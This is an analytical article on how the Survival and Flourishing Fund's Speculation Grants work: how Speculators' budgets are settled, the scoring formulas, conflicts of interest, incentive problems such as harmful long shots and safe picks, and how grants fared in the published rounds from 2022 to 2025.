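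The largest grant, $250,000, went to an organisation called Silent Cry. This is more than the $200,000 that Aaronson and Mowshowitz each started with, so either one Speculator had a larger budget by then or several contributed.

Three organisations appear more than once. The Language Model Safety Fund received $150,000 and $190,000; the Effective Institutions Project received $150,000 and then $20,000 twice; and 1Day Sooner, which advocates for volunteers in medical trials, received $50,000 and $25,000. SFF doesn't say whether these were separate decisions by different Speculators or later additions by the same one.

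Whether a proposal is funded can depend a lot on who reads it. When a reader suggested the Topos Institute, which researches an abstract branch of mathematics called category theory, Aaronson wanted a strong argument that category theory was among the best ways to improve the world, and he didn't include Topos in his nine grants. Topos still received a $50,000 Speculation Grant that year, presumably from someone who was easier to persuade.

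The list as a whole supports SFF's warning that these grants might not match its long-term vision. Only three of the 24 grants, worth $440,000, clearly went to AI safety. Two were for the Language Model Safety Fund, and one of $100,000 was for Yampolskiy's research group. Among the others was $20,000 for a caving society. SFF lists the purpose of every grant as general support, so readers can't tell from the list why anyone chose it. For example, a $57,000 grant to the Mathematics Foundation of America would be hard to explain without Aaronson's blog.

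### Conflicts of interest

SFF doesn't publish which Speculator approved each grant. For example, Yampolskiy is on the February 2025 list of Speculators, and his group received its grant in 2022. SFF doesn't say whether he was already a Speculator then, and any of the others could have approved the grant. There is no public evidence that he took part in the decision.

Such links are hard to avoid, because Tallinn and SFF want Speculators who know the field, and in a field as small as AI safety, those people tend to work for or with the organisations that apply. Aaronson had such ties too. He disclosed that he had been a student and a lecturer at Mathcamp, and he described one of the people involved in AddisCoder as a friend. Readers could therefore judge whether he was drawing on knowledge or showing favouritism, which they can't do when a Speculator is anonymous.

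Personal trust matters to Recommenders as well. Mowshowitz writes that in the 2024 round he was most confident when someone he trusted was running or vouching for a project, or when he could verify an accomplishment himself. He admits that this favours insiders and says he tried to correct for it, though probably not enough. A Speculator who decides alone has no meeting where a colleague might point out this bias.

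In the 2021 round, Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and voted on how to treat them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and couldn't direct money to it. SFF's public description of Speculation Grants has no similar rule for a Speculator who wants to fund an employer or a friend, though the separate instructions SFF gives Speculators may well contain one.

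SFF describes only one recusal rule, which applies later. When it scores a Speculator's pick, it leaves out any numbers that person gave as a Recommender. Benson-Tilsen, for example, was a Recommender for the 2026 theme round on human self-enhancement, the area in which he most wants to make Speculation Grants. The rule prevents his own numbers in that round from directly raising his budget.

As described, the rule covers only the score, so a Speculator's numbers can still count towards how much the round recommends for the organisation. The rule also doesn't remove the Speculator's influence in the meetings. If a Speculator persuades two other Recommenders that an organisation is excellent, those two will raise their own numbers, which SFF will count.

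## How a Speculator's budget is adjusted after the round

A Speculator's budget falls with each grant. After the Recommenders in a round evaluate the grant, the budget rises again by an amount that can be larger or smaller than the grant. That amount depends on what the Recommenders think of the grant, what they think of everyone else's grants, and how much Tallinn wants to put back in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains the procedure with an imaginary Speculator, Alice, and an imaginary applicant, the Beta Institute.

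### From the grant to a score

Alice starts with $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for Beta. SFF subtracts the $50,000 from her budget, leaving $150,000 for other grants, and records a $50,000 deduction from whatever the next round recommends for Beta. It also records an impact future, an entry that will change Alice's budget once the Recommenders evaluate the grant.

After the round, SFF runs the S-Process software again in what it calls evaluation mode. This run produces a value for the first $50,000 that went to Beta, because that is how much Alice gave, whereas the ordinary run produces an amount of money for each organisation.

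SFF expresses this value in "first dollars". It assigns a value of 1 to the most valuable dollar of Tallinn's money in the whole round. If the dollars in Beta's first $50,000 are worth 0.66 each on average, Alice's grant has a first-dollar value of $33,000. SFF caps the value of every dollar at 1, so a grant's first-dollar value can't exceed its size.

In the evaluation run, unlike the ordinary one, SFF deletes Alice's numbers if she is also a Recommender and removes any Funders other than Tallinn. Removing the other Funders keeps Alice's score from depending on how donors divide the funding. In a round with two Funders, for example, the other one might provide Beta's first $50,000, and Tallinn would then provide only later, less valuable dollars.

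SFF also switches off a discount factor and the Funder's option to hold money back. In an ordinary round, a Funder can keep some money if the remaining grants look too weak. Without that option, the software compares each grant only with other grants, so a weak grant that might otherwise have got no score presumably gets a low one.

SFF doesn't publish a formula for combining the Recommenders' opinions into a single value. It says only that the evaluation, like the round, uses marginal value functions. Tallinn's trust in each Recommender therefore probably affects how much that person's view of Beta counts.

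### From a score to a new budget

SFF adds up the first-dollar values of all the Speculation Grants it is evaluating. Tallinn then chooses a settlement budget, which is the total that will go back into all the Speculators' budgets together. (He can also let the S-Process choose the figure.) Two formulas do the rest:

normaliser = settlement budget ÷ total first-dollar value

settlement = first-dollar value of the grant × normaliser

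In SFF's example, Tallinn chooses a settlement budget three times the total first-dollar value, so the normaliser is 3. Alice's grant settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her new budget is

$200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000.

Alice has directed $50,000 to Beta and can now direct $49,000 more than she could at the start.

The normaliser multiplies the value of the grants, not the money spent on them, so a normaliser of 3 doesn't necessarily triple the program. If the Recommenders valued every Speculation Grant in the round at 66 cents on the dollar, as they valued Alice's, Tallinn would put back $1.98 for each dollar spent. If they valued the average grant at 30 cents on the dollar, he would put back only 90 cents and the program would shrink. SFF's example leaves out the other grants, so it doesn't show whether the program would grow or shrink.

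### What it takes to break even

Let g be the size of a grant and f its first-dollar value. Let G and F be the totals of these for all the Speculation Grants in the round, and let B be the settlement budget. The Speculator spends g and gets back f × B/F, so the budget grows if

f/g > (F/G) × (G/B).

The left side is the value per dollar of the Speculator's own grant. F/G is the average value per dollar of all the grants, weighted by grant size. If Tallinn puts back exactly what the Speculators spent, then B = G and the condition becomes f/g > F/G, so a Speculator's budget grows only if their grant has a higher value per dollar than this average.

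Suppose Alice's $50,000 grant is worth $33,000 in first dollars, and another Speculator, Bob, made a $100,000 grant worth $30,000. Alice's grant is worth 66 cents per dollar and Bob's 30 cents, with an average of 42 cents. If the settlement budget is $150,000, the normaliser is 150 ÷ 63, or about 2.38. Alice gets back about $78,600 and Bob about $71,400. Their combined budget is still $150,000, but about $28,600 of it has moved from Bob to Alice.

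Tallinn can help or hurt both of them by choosing a different total:

| Settlement budget | Alice gets back | Bob gets back | Change for Alice | Change for Bob | Value per dollar needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | $39,300 | $35,700 | −$10,700 | −$64,300 | 0.84 |
| $150,000 | $78,600 | $71,400 | +$28,600 | −$28,600 | 0.42 |
| $300,000 | $157,100 | $142,900 | +$107,100 | +$42,900 | 0.21 |

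Alice, the better grantmaker, gets 33/63, or 52%, of the settlement budget in every row. She gains influence while Bob loses it only if the total is between about $95,500 and $210,000. Below that range both lose influence, and above it both gain.

The scores are relative, so if the Recommenders had valued both grants at half as much, Alice and Bob would have got back the same amounts. But if they had valued only Bob's grant more highly, at $66,000, it would have matched Alice's at 66 cents per dollar. With a settlement budget of $150,000, Alice would then have got back $50,000 instead of $78,600, even though the evaluation of her own grant had not changed.

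Small advantages can compound over several rounds. A Speculator who starts with $200,000, spends all of it each round and always gets back 20% more than they spent would have about $415,000 after four rounds, compared with about $82,000 for one who always gets back 20% less. In practice the gap would probably grow more slowly, because as money moves to the better Speculators, the average they have to beat rises.

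A Speculator who makes no grants has nothing to settle and keeps the same budget. In a round with a small settlement budget, that Speculator would end up with a larger budget than many colleagues who had made good grants. SFF's description doesn't mention any penalty for leaving a budget unused.

### How the size of a grant matters

The value a Recommender's curve gives to each further dollar for an organisation can stay level or fall, but not rise. Someone who works on the S-Process explains in the comments on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* that the software enforces this. A Speculator who doubles a grant will therefore normally get less than double the score.

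Suppose the first dollar to an organisation is worth 0.9, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $300,000. Suppose also that the normaliser is 2 and the grant is too small compared with all the others to change it much.

| Speculation Grant | First-dollar value | Settlement | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $8,850 | $17,700 | +$7,700 |
| $50,000 | $41,250 | $82,500 | +$32,500 |
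| $100,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 | +$50,000 |
| $200,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 | +$40,000 |

The $10,000 grant has the best return per dollar but adds little to the budget. The gain is largest, at about $53,000, for a grant of roughly $133,000. At that size the next dollar is worth 0.5, so it costs the Speculator $1 and brings back $1. Each dollar beyond that brings back less than it costs, although a $200,000 grant still makes a profit.

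A Speculator who only wanted a bigger budget would stop at $133,000. One who thought the organisation needed $200,000 could give it that much and end up with a budget $40,000 larger than before. The rule therefore leaves Speculators some room to be generous to organisations that the Recommenders like.

It's less clear what happens when several Speculators fund the same organisation. In the 2025 results, the Secure AI Project has $520,000 in Speculation Grants and a centre at the RAND Corporation has $490,000. Both amounts are more than a typical Speculator's whole budget of $400,000, so each recipient probably had more than one backer.

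If two Speculators each gave $50,000 to the organisation in the table, the first $50,000 would be worth $41,250 and the next $50,000 only $33,750, for a total of $75,000. SFF's formula, read literally, treats both grants as the first $50,000, so the two Speculators would be credited with $82,500 between them. SFF may well handle such cases differently, but its public description covers only a single grant to a single organisation.

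### What Speculators don't know when they choose

Alice approves her grant before she knows the normaliser, which depends on the other grants Speculators make, how the Recommenders value them all and the total Tallinn picks afterwards. The same commenter points out that Alice also doesn't know who the Recommenders will be.

SFF also calls the whole procedure non-binding. This is understandable for an unusual scheme still in development, but the uncertainty weakens the incentive because a Speculator can't predict how much a good grant will earn.

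The scores are probably rough. The Recommenders dealt with more than 200 applications in 2026. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, about a new funding platform that Habryka has built on the same basic method, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that nobody could keep track of that many at once and that the process "was clearly breaking down". He adds that the value of a marginal dollar had to combine many conflicting considerations in one number. Mowshowitz had taken part in four rounds and still viewed SFF positively overall.

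Errors in the scores directly affect the budgets. If hurried Recommenders had valued Alice's grant at $25,000 instead of $33,000, she would have got back about $68,200 of the $150,000 instead of $78,600. Bob would have gained the difference of about $10,400 without doing anything. Such errors should partly cancel out over many grants, but this could take a long time for a Speculator who makes two or three grants a year.

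### Why the published recommendation is only a rough guide

SFF publishes the amount recommended for each organisation in a round, but not the first-dollar values or the settlements. The recommended amount is related to the score of the Speculator who backed the organisation early, but it doesn't measure the same thing.

The size of a recommendation mostly shows how much money an organisation can use well, but a settlement depends on how valuable the first part of that money is. Suppose two organisations each have a Speculation Grant of $50,000. The first can use only $50,000, worth an average of 0.9 per dollar, and the round recommends that amount. The second gets a recommendation of $500,000, but its first $50,000 is worth only 0.6 per dollar. The first grant scores $45,000 and the second scores $30,000.

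A mistake in a Recommender's curve can also have a large effect on the recommendation and almost none on the settlement. The Recommender who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* describes a colleague in the 2026 round whose curves at first reached zero by $1.7 million for every applicant. The colleague extended some of them after the author objected. (Another Recommender commented that the curves may have been theirs and that the figure made more sense in context.)

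If such a curve starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to zero at $1.7 million, the first $50,000 is worth about $49,300. Moving the zero point to $3.4 million adds less than $400 to that value. But it also moves the point where the next dollar is worth 0.5 from $850,000 to $1.7 million, so the recommendation could double.

In 2025, the two figures could differ further because Tallinn could make final adjustments to the published amounts after the Recommenders had finished. Applicants who accepted matching pledges also got a boost, and SFF doesn't say whether it counts the boost when scoring a Speculation Grant. This could matter a great deal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, because $1,392,000 of its $1,607,000 recommendation was a matching pledge.

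The amount also depended on which Recommenders liked an organisation. The three people in the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, several times SFF's estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The three in the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. The simulated "mean" Recommender also added to some totals, including $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the AI safety group FAR AI. SFF doesn't say whether it includes this simulated Recommender in the evaluation run.

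Finally, if Alice is also a Recommender, her own curves may account for most of the money recommended for Beta. They don't count towards her score, so the settlement might still be small.

An outsider can usually tell from the recommendation whether a Speculation Grant did reasonably well or partly fell short, but not how much budget the Speculator got back. Because curves can't rise, a recommendation larger than the grant generally means that every dollar of the grant was worth at least as much as the last dollar the round would have given. A recommendation smaller than the grant suggests that some of the grant was worth less than that.

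### When a grant settles

A grant settles with the round that evaluates it, and until then the Speculator's budget stays reduced by the full amount of the grant. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guidance for 2026, grants that Speculators approve after a round's cutoff date settle in the next round SFF announces.

Missing the main round by a few days can therefore delay a budget adjustment by a year. If the next main round follows the same calendar, a Speculator who spent $200,000 of a $400,000 budget on 10 May 2026, four days too late for the main round, has only the remaining $200,000 to grant until September 2027.

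SFF also settles grants less often than it used to. When it held two rounds a year, a Speculator with a $400,000 budget who spent it all and broke even each round could direct $800,000 a year. With one main round a year, the same Speculator can direct only $400,000, so SFF would have to double budgets to keep yearly giving the same.

For the 2026 theme rounds, SFF defines the top dollar separately for each round. A score of 0.8 in the climate change round therefore means 80% as good as the best dollar in that round, which could be worth more or less than the best dollar in the main round. SFF doesn't say in its public guidance whether each theme round has its own settlement budget. If they all share one, a Speculator might do better by backing a decent applicant in a weak round than a very good one in a strong round.

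### How the program has grown

SFF has published the approximate size of the whole program at three points:

| Date | Speculators | Combined budget | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the program, 2022 | About 20 | About $4 million | $200,000 |
| December 2022 | About 20 | About $10 million | $500,000 |
| February 2025 | About 40 | About $20 million | $500,000 |

The average budget jumped in 2022 mainly because Tallinn doubled the Speculators' budgets, rather than because of good scores. He did this after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, which left many organisations without grants they had been counting on. Doubling the original $4 million gives $8 million. The other $2 million or so could have come from generous settlements or further top-ups, and some of it may be rounding, since SFF's forum announcement gives only approximate figures.

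The later growth to $20 million is harder to explain. The change in the combined budget over any period is

settlement budgets − grants made + budgets for new Speculators + other top-ups,

less anything SFF withdraws from people who leave. If SFF gave each of 20 new Speculators $500,000, that alone would explain the extra $10 million, and the settlements would only have replaced what Speculators spent. If the newcomers got $200,000 each, they would account for $4 million, and the other $6 million would have to come from settlements larger than the grants or from top-ups. The public figures fit both possibilities.

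Individual budgets are also mostly private. Aaronson disclosed that he started with $200,000, but he doesn't say in his posts about the grants how his budget changed after a settlement. SFF doesn't appear to have published any individual's current budget, or the settlement budget or normaliser from any round. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the procedure has achieved its purpose of giving the most money to Speculators with good records.

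The totals show roughly how much Tallinn would have had to put back to keep the program the same size. For 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $3.99 million that Speculators had already granted within the recommended amounts and $0.85 million beyond them, or $4.84 million in total. The total for 2025 is $7.67 million. That figure leaves out grants to any organisations for which the round recommended nothing, so the amount needed may have been higher.

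Tallinn can replace most of what the Speculators spend, or let their budgets grow, without giving away much more in total, because SFF deducts Speculation Grants from what the round recommends. Of the $7.67 million in Speculation Grants in 2025, only $0.59 million was more than the organisations would have received anyway.

The next settlement will probably need to be larger. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF, said in its reply to *SFF is very suboptimal* that Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May 2026 alone. Tallinn would have to put back at least that much to keep the 2026 grants from shrinking the Speculators' combined budget.

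## How the scoring rule can reward the wrong grants

SFF's settlement rule gives larger budgets to Speculators whose grants the Recommenders value highly. But the grants that score highest don't always do the most good. A risky grant that does harm may score no worse than one that fails harmlessly, and a grant to an organisation that the round would have funded anyway may score highest.

### Bets that are harmful on average

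A rule that can't score harm below zero gives Speculators a reason to gamble, as the commenter on SFF's forum announcement warned in December 2022. SFF's public description includes no penalty for harmful grants, so a project that is harmful on average may still be attractive if it has a small chance of looking very successful.

Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 10% chance of doing $50,000 worth of good and a 90% chance of doing $50,000 worth of harm. Its true expected value is

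0.1 × $50,000 − 0.9 × $50,000 = −$40,000.

If harm counts as zero, its expected score is

0.1 × $50,000 + 0.9 × $0 = +$5,000.

The rule makes a clearly bad grant look slightly good. But the Speculator has spent $50,000 of budget on it. With a normaliser of 3, as in SFF's example, the grant brings back $15,000 on average, so the average loss is $35,000. The Speculator could expect a gain only if the normaliser were above 10.

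Risky grants with better odds of success are more worrying. With a normaliser of 3, if a grant will score either its full amount or nothing, the scoring rule rewards it on average when its chance of success is above one in three, no matter how much harm it would do if it failed.

| $50,000 grant | True expected value | Expected score | Average change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of +$50,000, 90% chance of −$50,000 | −$40,000 | $5,000 | −$35,000 |
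| 40% chance of +$50,000, 60% chance of −$50,000 | −$10,000 | $20,000 | +$10,000 |
| 40% chance of +$50,000, 60% chance of −$500,000 | −$280,000 | $20,000 | +$10,000 |
| Certain to be worth $20,000 | +$20,000 | $20,000 | +$10,000 |

A Speculator who cared only about the average size of their budget would value the last three grants equally. They would do better with an ordinary good grant, such as Alice's at 66 cents on the dollar, so the temptation is greatest for someone who can't find one.

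The commenter had in mind a more extreme gamble, with a 10% chance of being worth more than all the other Speculation Grants combined. Even if it succeeded, SFF's cap of 1 per dollar would limit a $50,000 grant's score to $50,000. But SFF measures every grant against the most valuable dollar in the round, so such a success would also lower everyone else's scores.

Suppose the other Speculation Grants total $1 million and would normally score $500,000, and Tallinn puts back the $1.05 million that Speculators spent. If the gamble only matches the best dollar in the round, it gets 50/550 of the $1.05 million, or about $95,000. If it turns out to be ten times as good as any other dollar, the other grants' combined score falls to $50,000 and the gamble gets half the money, or $525,000. A 10% chance of $525,000 is worth $52,500, slightly more than the $50,000 the grant cost.

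So the long shot can make money on average, but only in unusual conditions. It would have to be ten times better than the best dollar offered to any applicant in the round. Tallinn, who chooses the total settlement budget after the evaluation, would also have to let one Speculator take half of it. If he kept the normaliser at 3, the same success would bring back only $150,000, and the bet would lose money on average.

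The timing of the score also protects SFF, because Recommenders usually evaluate a grant before anyone knows how the work turned out. If they estimate the same odds as the Speculator, they should consider the grant harmful and give it nothing. The Speculator therefore gains from the bet only if the outcome becomes clear very quickly or the Recommenders misjudge the risk. They might well misjudge it, because an application describes a project's promise at length and probably includes much less about its dangers.

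The same timing means harm that appears later never affects the budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant. If a project looks excellent in September and causes an accident two years later, its backer keeps the larger budget.

SFF also relies on whom it chooses as Speculators. They can't keep any of the money, their reputations are at stake, and SFF can refuse a suggestion. Mowshowitz writes that SFF is unusually good at getting participants to agree not to game the system and at shutting out those who try. He was mainly describing the rounds, but SFF would probably respond the same way to a Speculator who repeatedly backed harmful long shots, though it would have more trouble stopping an honest one who underestimates a danger.

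### Making harm count

SFF could let scores go below zero, but its present formula could then produce gains and losses much larger than the settlement budget. Suppose Alice's grant scores $33,000 and Bob's scores −$30,000. The total is only $3,000, so a settlement budget of $150,000 gives a normaliser of 50. Alice would gain $1.65 million and Bob would lose $1.5 million.

One fix would be to calculate the normaliser from the positive scores alone. Alice would then get $150,000, and Bob would lose about $136,000 on top of the $100,000 he had already spent. But a Speculator can't lose more than their whole budget, so a penalty would do little to deter someone with $20,000 left, however much damage the grant might do.

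Penalties would also discourage some good grants. Recommenders often disagree about whether a project in AI policy or biosecurity helps or harms, and a Speculator who could lose several times the cost of a grant might avoid those fields.

### The debate over impact markets

The commenter had co-written a longer version of the argument, about markets in certificates of impact. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), Owen Cotton-Barratt and a forum user called Ofer point out that a disastrous project's certificate is worth nothing, the same as a useless project's. Investors can therefore profit from a project that everyone expects to do harm, as long as it has some chance of doing good.

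Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (2022) gives the example of a $1 million project to cure malaria in Senegal that would create $5 million in value, but has a 25% chance of giving people cancer and doing $100 million of damage. On average, the project would do more than $20 million of harm, but an amoral investor would still expect to receive $3.75 million because nobody can make the investor pay for the cancer.

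Buyers could refuse to pay more than a project was worth in expectation before it began. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this would work, partly because success makes the original risk look smaller. They also argue that careful buyers can't keep prices down if investors expect even one careless buyer to appear later. The second problem hardly affects SFF, where Tallinn is the only "buyer" and nobody can resell an impact future.

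One reply to their post proposed that participants put up collateral that a funder could destroy if the project turned out to be harmful. Another suggested compulsory insurance. Either would be difficult in an open market, where traders might move to a rival exchange with looser rules. SFF could do something similar more easily, since it already holds every Speculator's budget and could deduct a penalty from it.

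Other replies questioned whether the problem was specific to impact markets. Investors in ordinary companies also lose at most what they put in, and one commenter noted that limited liability exists partly because people would otherwise invest too little in new ventures. Cotton-Barratt answered that a harmful business usually stops growing, and its victims can sue. He worried more about projects whose effects last even if nobody continues them. Much of the work SFF supports could have such effects.

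The team building the impact market that prompted much of this discussion said that prize contests had long existed without routinely causing catastrophes. It also promised to vet projects and said it could shut down its marketplace. Team member Dawn Drescher wrote an imaginary debate in which the critic concedes that prizes awarded within months are safer, because the judges still know little more than the original backers did. The real critic disowned the script, but the point about timing counts in SFF's favour.

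A designer of impact certificates, commenting on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, expected current designs to make the AI alignment problem worse. Much AI progress consists of knowledge and software that anyone can use, so a market that rewards public goods would tend to reward faster AI progress too. SFF's Recommenders can mark such work down, so the outcome depends on their views about AI risk rather than on general demand for public goods.

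### The unilateralist's curse

Speculators who don't care about their budgets can also make harmful grants, because of the unilateralist's curse. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) and showed that it arises even if everyone wants only the common good.

In a larger group, the most optimistic member is likely to be further from the truth. If each Speculator has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a harmful grant, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one approves it is about 33% with the original 20 Speculators and 55% with 40.

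The scoring rule can make this worse. If the hope of a larger budget raised each person's chance of approving the grant from 2% to 4%, the chance that at least one of the 40 would approve it would rise from 55% to 80%. The commenter on SFF's announcement added that a gamble is most attractive when nobody else will fund it, because a sole backer doesn't have to share the credit. The rule therefore increases a Speculator's possible reward for backing a grant alone, even though being alone ought to make them more cautious.

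Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support the principle, as Bostrom and his co-authors themselves concede. SFF has particular reason to take this objection seriously, because it created Speculators to fund things without waiting for a group to agree.

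*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is less severe for people who allow for their own fallibility. A Speculator could ask why nobody else has funded a project, but the others may not have opened the application. If Speculators shared their reasons for rejecting applications as well as news of their grants, they could more easily tell a neglected project from one that several people had considered and found dangerous.

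Habryka's newer platform offers another safeguard. Funders who use its payment services can choose to review each unilateral grant themselves, have staff run through a checklist, or have the money sent as fast as possible (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). A quick check for serious danger would delay a grant by a few days but wouldn't require anyone to agree that the project was worth funding.

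### Safe picks

A Speculator can also score well by funding an organisation that needs no help. SFF scores the value of the first dollars an organisation receives, and doesn't subtract what would have happened without the early grant.

Suppose a Speculator can give $100,000 to either of two organisations. The first is well known, has a year of reserves and would get $500,000 from the round anyway. The second will close before the round ends unless someone helps. If a year's delay reduces the value of the first organisation's work by 20%, getting the $100,000 seven months sooner adds about $11,000 in value.

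| | Established organisation | Group about to close |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per dollar | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Score | $95,000 | $60,000 |
| Amount returned with a normaliser of 2 | $190,000 | $120,000 |
| Value added by the early grant | About $11,000 | $60,000 |

The grant to the established organisation earns the Speculator $70,000 more in future budget, even though the grant to the struggling group does over five times as much good.

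Alexander describes a similar problem in impact markets. If everyone knows that a $1 million project will be worth $5 million, whoever buys its certificates first can resell them at a large profit without having discovered anything. A Speculator who quickly funds the obvious favourites also gains influence without showing any skill at finding neglected projects.

However, speed can be worth much more than in the example. If an organisation has found an excellent researcher who will take another job by June, a promise of money in December is useless. Even a well-funded organisation may delay hiring until it knows what the round will give. A commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* understood the increase in Speculation Grant budgets after FTX's collapse as a way to bring more of the next round's money forward to meet acute needs, since the main round's budget wasn't growing.

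Rewarding early support of obvious choices can also be useful. Donors often hold back when they expect a larger funder to step in, and a commenter on *When you donate can matter more than where* called this a particularly bad outcome. Under SFF's rule, Speculators don't have this reason to wait, because the round will restore some or all of their budget. As a result, a strong applicant may get its money months earlier.

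Safe picks do the most harm when they use up money that more urgent applicants need. That may not happen often, since Speculators approved about $8 million in spring 2026, well below their last published combined budget. A favourite that only needs to enter the round can also do so with $10,000, which leaves the rest of the budget for others.

SFF could ask Recommenders to score the difference that early money made, but they would have to guess what would have happened without it, and applicants would have a reason to exaggerate their troubles. Recommenders also have little information to go on at present. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that they paid too little attention to how soon applicants would run out of money, and SFF's reply notes that applicants may leave the question about urgency blank.

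Lightcone Commons repays grantors differently. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. A grant to an obvious favourite therefore restores only what the grantor spent, unless a funder chooses to add a bonus. Habryka encourages funders to increase the budgets of people whose grants are rated highly impactful in the round, and to repay part of a grant that narrowly misses the funding cutoff. Safe picks wouldn't automatically increase a Speculator's influence under this system, but they would still be the surest way to keep it.

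### Guessing what the Recommenders will like

Speculators gain by predicting the next Recommenders' opinions, whether or not those opinions are right. This is difficult because the panel changes each year and, according to SFF, the outcome of a round varies with who reviews it.

Suppose Alice believes an unusual project is worth 90 cents on the dollar. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the next Recommenders will agree and a 70% chance that they will value it at 10 cents, so its expected score is 34 cents. She could instead fund a conventional project that she and any likely group of Recommenders would value at 50 cents.

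With a normaliser of 2, a $50,000 grant to the conventional project restores her budget exactly. The unusual project brings back $34,000 on average, so choosing it costs her $16,000 in future budget, even though she estimates that it does $20,000 more good.

If this were Alice's last round as a Speculator, she should choose the unusual project. But if she expects to spend that $16,000 on conventional grants and recover it every year, it would do $8,000 of good each time, and after three rounds the loss of that good would outweigh the gain from the unusual project. Her reason to choose conventional grants therefore gets stronger the longer she expects the program to last.

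Following the Recommenders would be less of a problem if they were reliably better judges than the Speculators. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 Recommender considered several colleagues predictably bad choices and said that most, like the writer, had never done the job before. Nobody was responsible for tracking applicants from year to year, and the writer read no application in full. Another Recommender from that round endorsed the criticisms. SFF replied that Recommenders divided the applications among themselves and had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200.

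Even so, the author thought that SFF's decisions probably achieved over half the value that a better system could with the same money. A Speculator's unpopular choice may also be wrong. Without some outside judgement, Tallinn would find it hard to tell whether a Speculator had unusual insight or unusual blind spots.

SFF's main answer is that Speculators are free to ignore the Recommenders' tastes, and Aaronson's grants to maths programs suggest this freedom is real. But a Speculator who uses it every year may gradually run out of budget, while colleagues with more conventional tastes gain influence. SFF could protect this freedom by making part of each Speculator's budget independent of scores.

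More information would help Speculators too. One of Alexander's reviewers suggested that funders publish what they would have paid for a list of past grants, so that investors could learn how funders judge grants. If SFF published the scores of old Speculation Grants, Speculators could see which kinds of work Recommenders had undervalued and argue about it openly. But publishing the scores might also make some Speculators better at telling Recommenders what they want to hear.

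### Luck and small samples

*Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues for giving individuals their own grant budgets partly because this makes it easy to find talented people and give them more money if they make good grants. That requires knowing who made good grants, which is difficult after one round.

Suppose one Speculator's grants are worth 60 cents on the dollar on average and another's are worth 50. Individual scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 30 cents, partly because some projects are better than others and partly because Recommenders make mistakes. If each Speculator makes three equal grants and the deviations are independent and roughly normal, the better one gets the higher average score only about 66% of the time. This rises to about 90% with thirty grants each, which would take ten years at three grants a year.

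Meanwhile, luck has a large effect on budgets. Suppose the second Speculator is exactly average, spends a full budget of $400,000 on three equal grants, and Tallinn replaces what everyone spent. Scores one standard deviation above or below their average would leave them with about $540,000 or $260,000. About a third of the time, the result would fall outside that range.

Making many small grants does less to even out scoring errors than it seems to. If the Recommenders in one round happen to dislike a field, they may undervalue all thirty of a Speculator's grants in it, and these errors won't cancel out. Scores from several rounds would be better evidence because different Recommenders would have judged the grants.

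SFF could reduce the effect of luck by returning half of each grant automatically and letting the scores determine the other half. In the example above, the range would narrow to about $330,000 to $470,000. Skilled Speculators would then gain influence more slowly, but an unlucky one would keep enough budget to show in later rounds whether the first result was typical. Under the present rule, a Speculator who spends everything on grants that score zero has no budget left unless SFF or Tallinn replaces it.

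## How the picks fared in the published results

In SFF's published results, Speculators gave an organisation more than the Recommenders later thought it should get with 7 of 12 grants in the second half of 2023 and 7 of 82 in 2025. Speculators may have become better at choosing, but their grants also shrank, the rounds grew, and the later tables leave out the grants that did worst.

### How to read the tables

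The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 table lists the AI safety group Palisade Research at $586,000 ($230,000)†. The round recommended $586,000 in total, including the $230,000 Speculation Grant shown in parentheses, so Palisade was due another $356,000. If the Speculation Grant is the larger figure, the difference is the amount by which it exceeded the round's recommendation.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 table adds matching pledges in curly braces. It lists a recommendation of $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with $95,000 in parentheses and $500,000 in braces. That leaves $1,440,000 still to come unconditionally.

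An asterisk means a Recommender wanted to disown the recommendation publicly. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, has two asterisks in 2025, so at least two of the twelve Recommenders objected. Its Speculation Grant of $305,000 still counts as a success in any comparison of the two columns, because the round's recommendation was $667,000.

The comparison is still only a rough guide to what a Speculator got back in the settlement.

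### Six rounds compared

The table below covers the main rounds from 2022 to 2025. Each percentage is the excess as a share of all Speculation Grant money listed in that round.

| Round | Recommended in total | Speculation Grants listed | Their total | Median grant | Grants above the recommendation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | $8.1 million | 9 | $735,000 | $50,000 | 5 | $135,000 (18%) |
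| 2022, second half | $10 million | 6 | $667,000 | $50,000 | 1 | $4,000 (1%) |
| 2023, first half | $21 million | 11 | $2.17 million | $155,000 | 1 | $199,000 (9%) |
| 2023, second half | $9.2 million | 12 | $3.70 million | $262,500 | 7 | $2.18 million (59%) |
| 2024 | $19.0 million | 71 | $4.83 million | $20,000 | 7 | $0.85 million (18%) |
| 2025 | $34.3 million | 82 | $7.67 million | $40,000 | 7 | $0.59 million (8%) |

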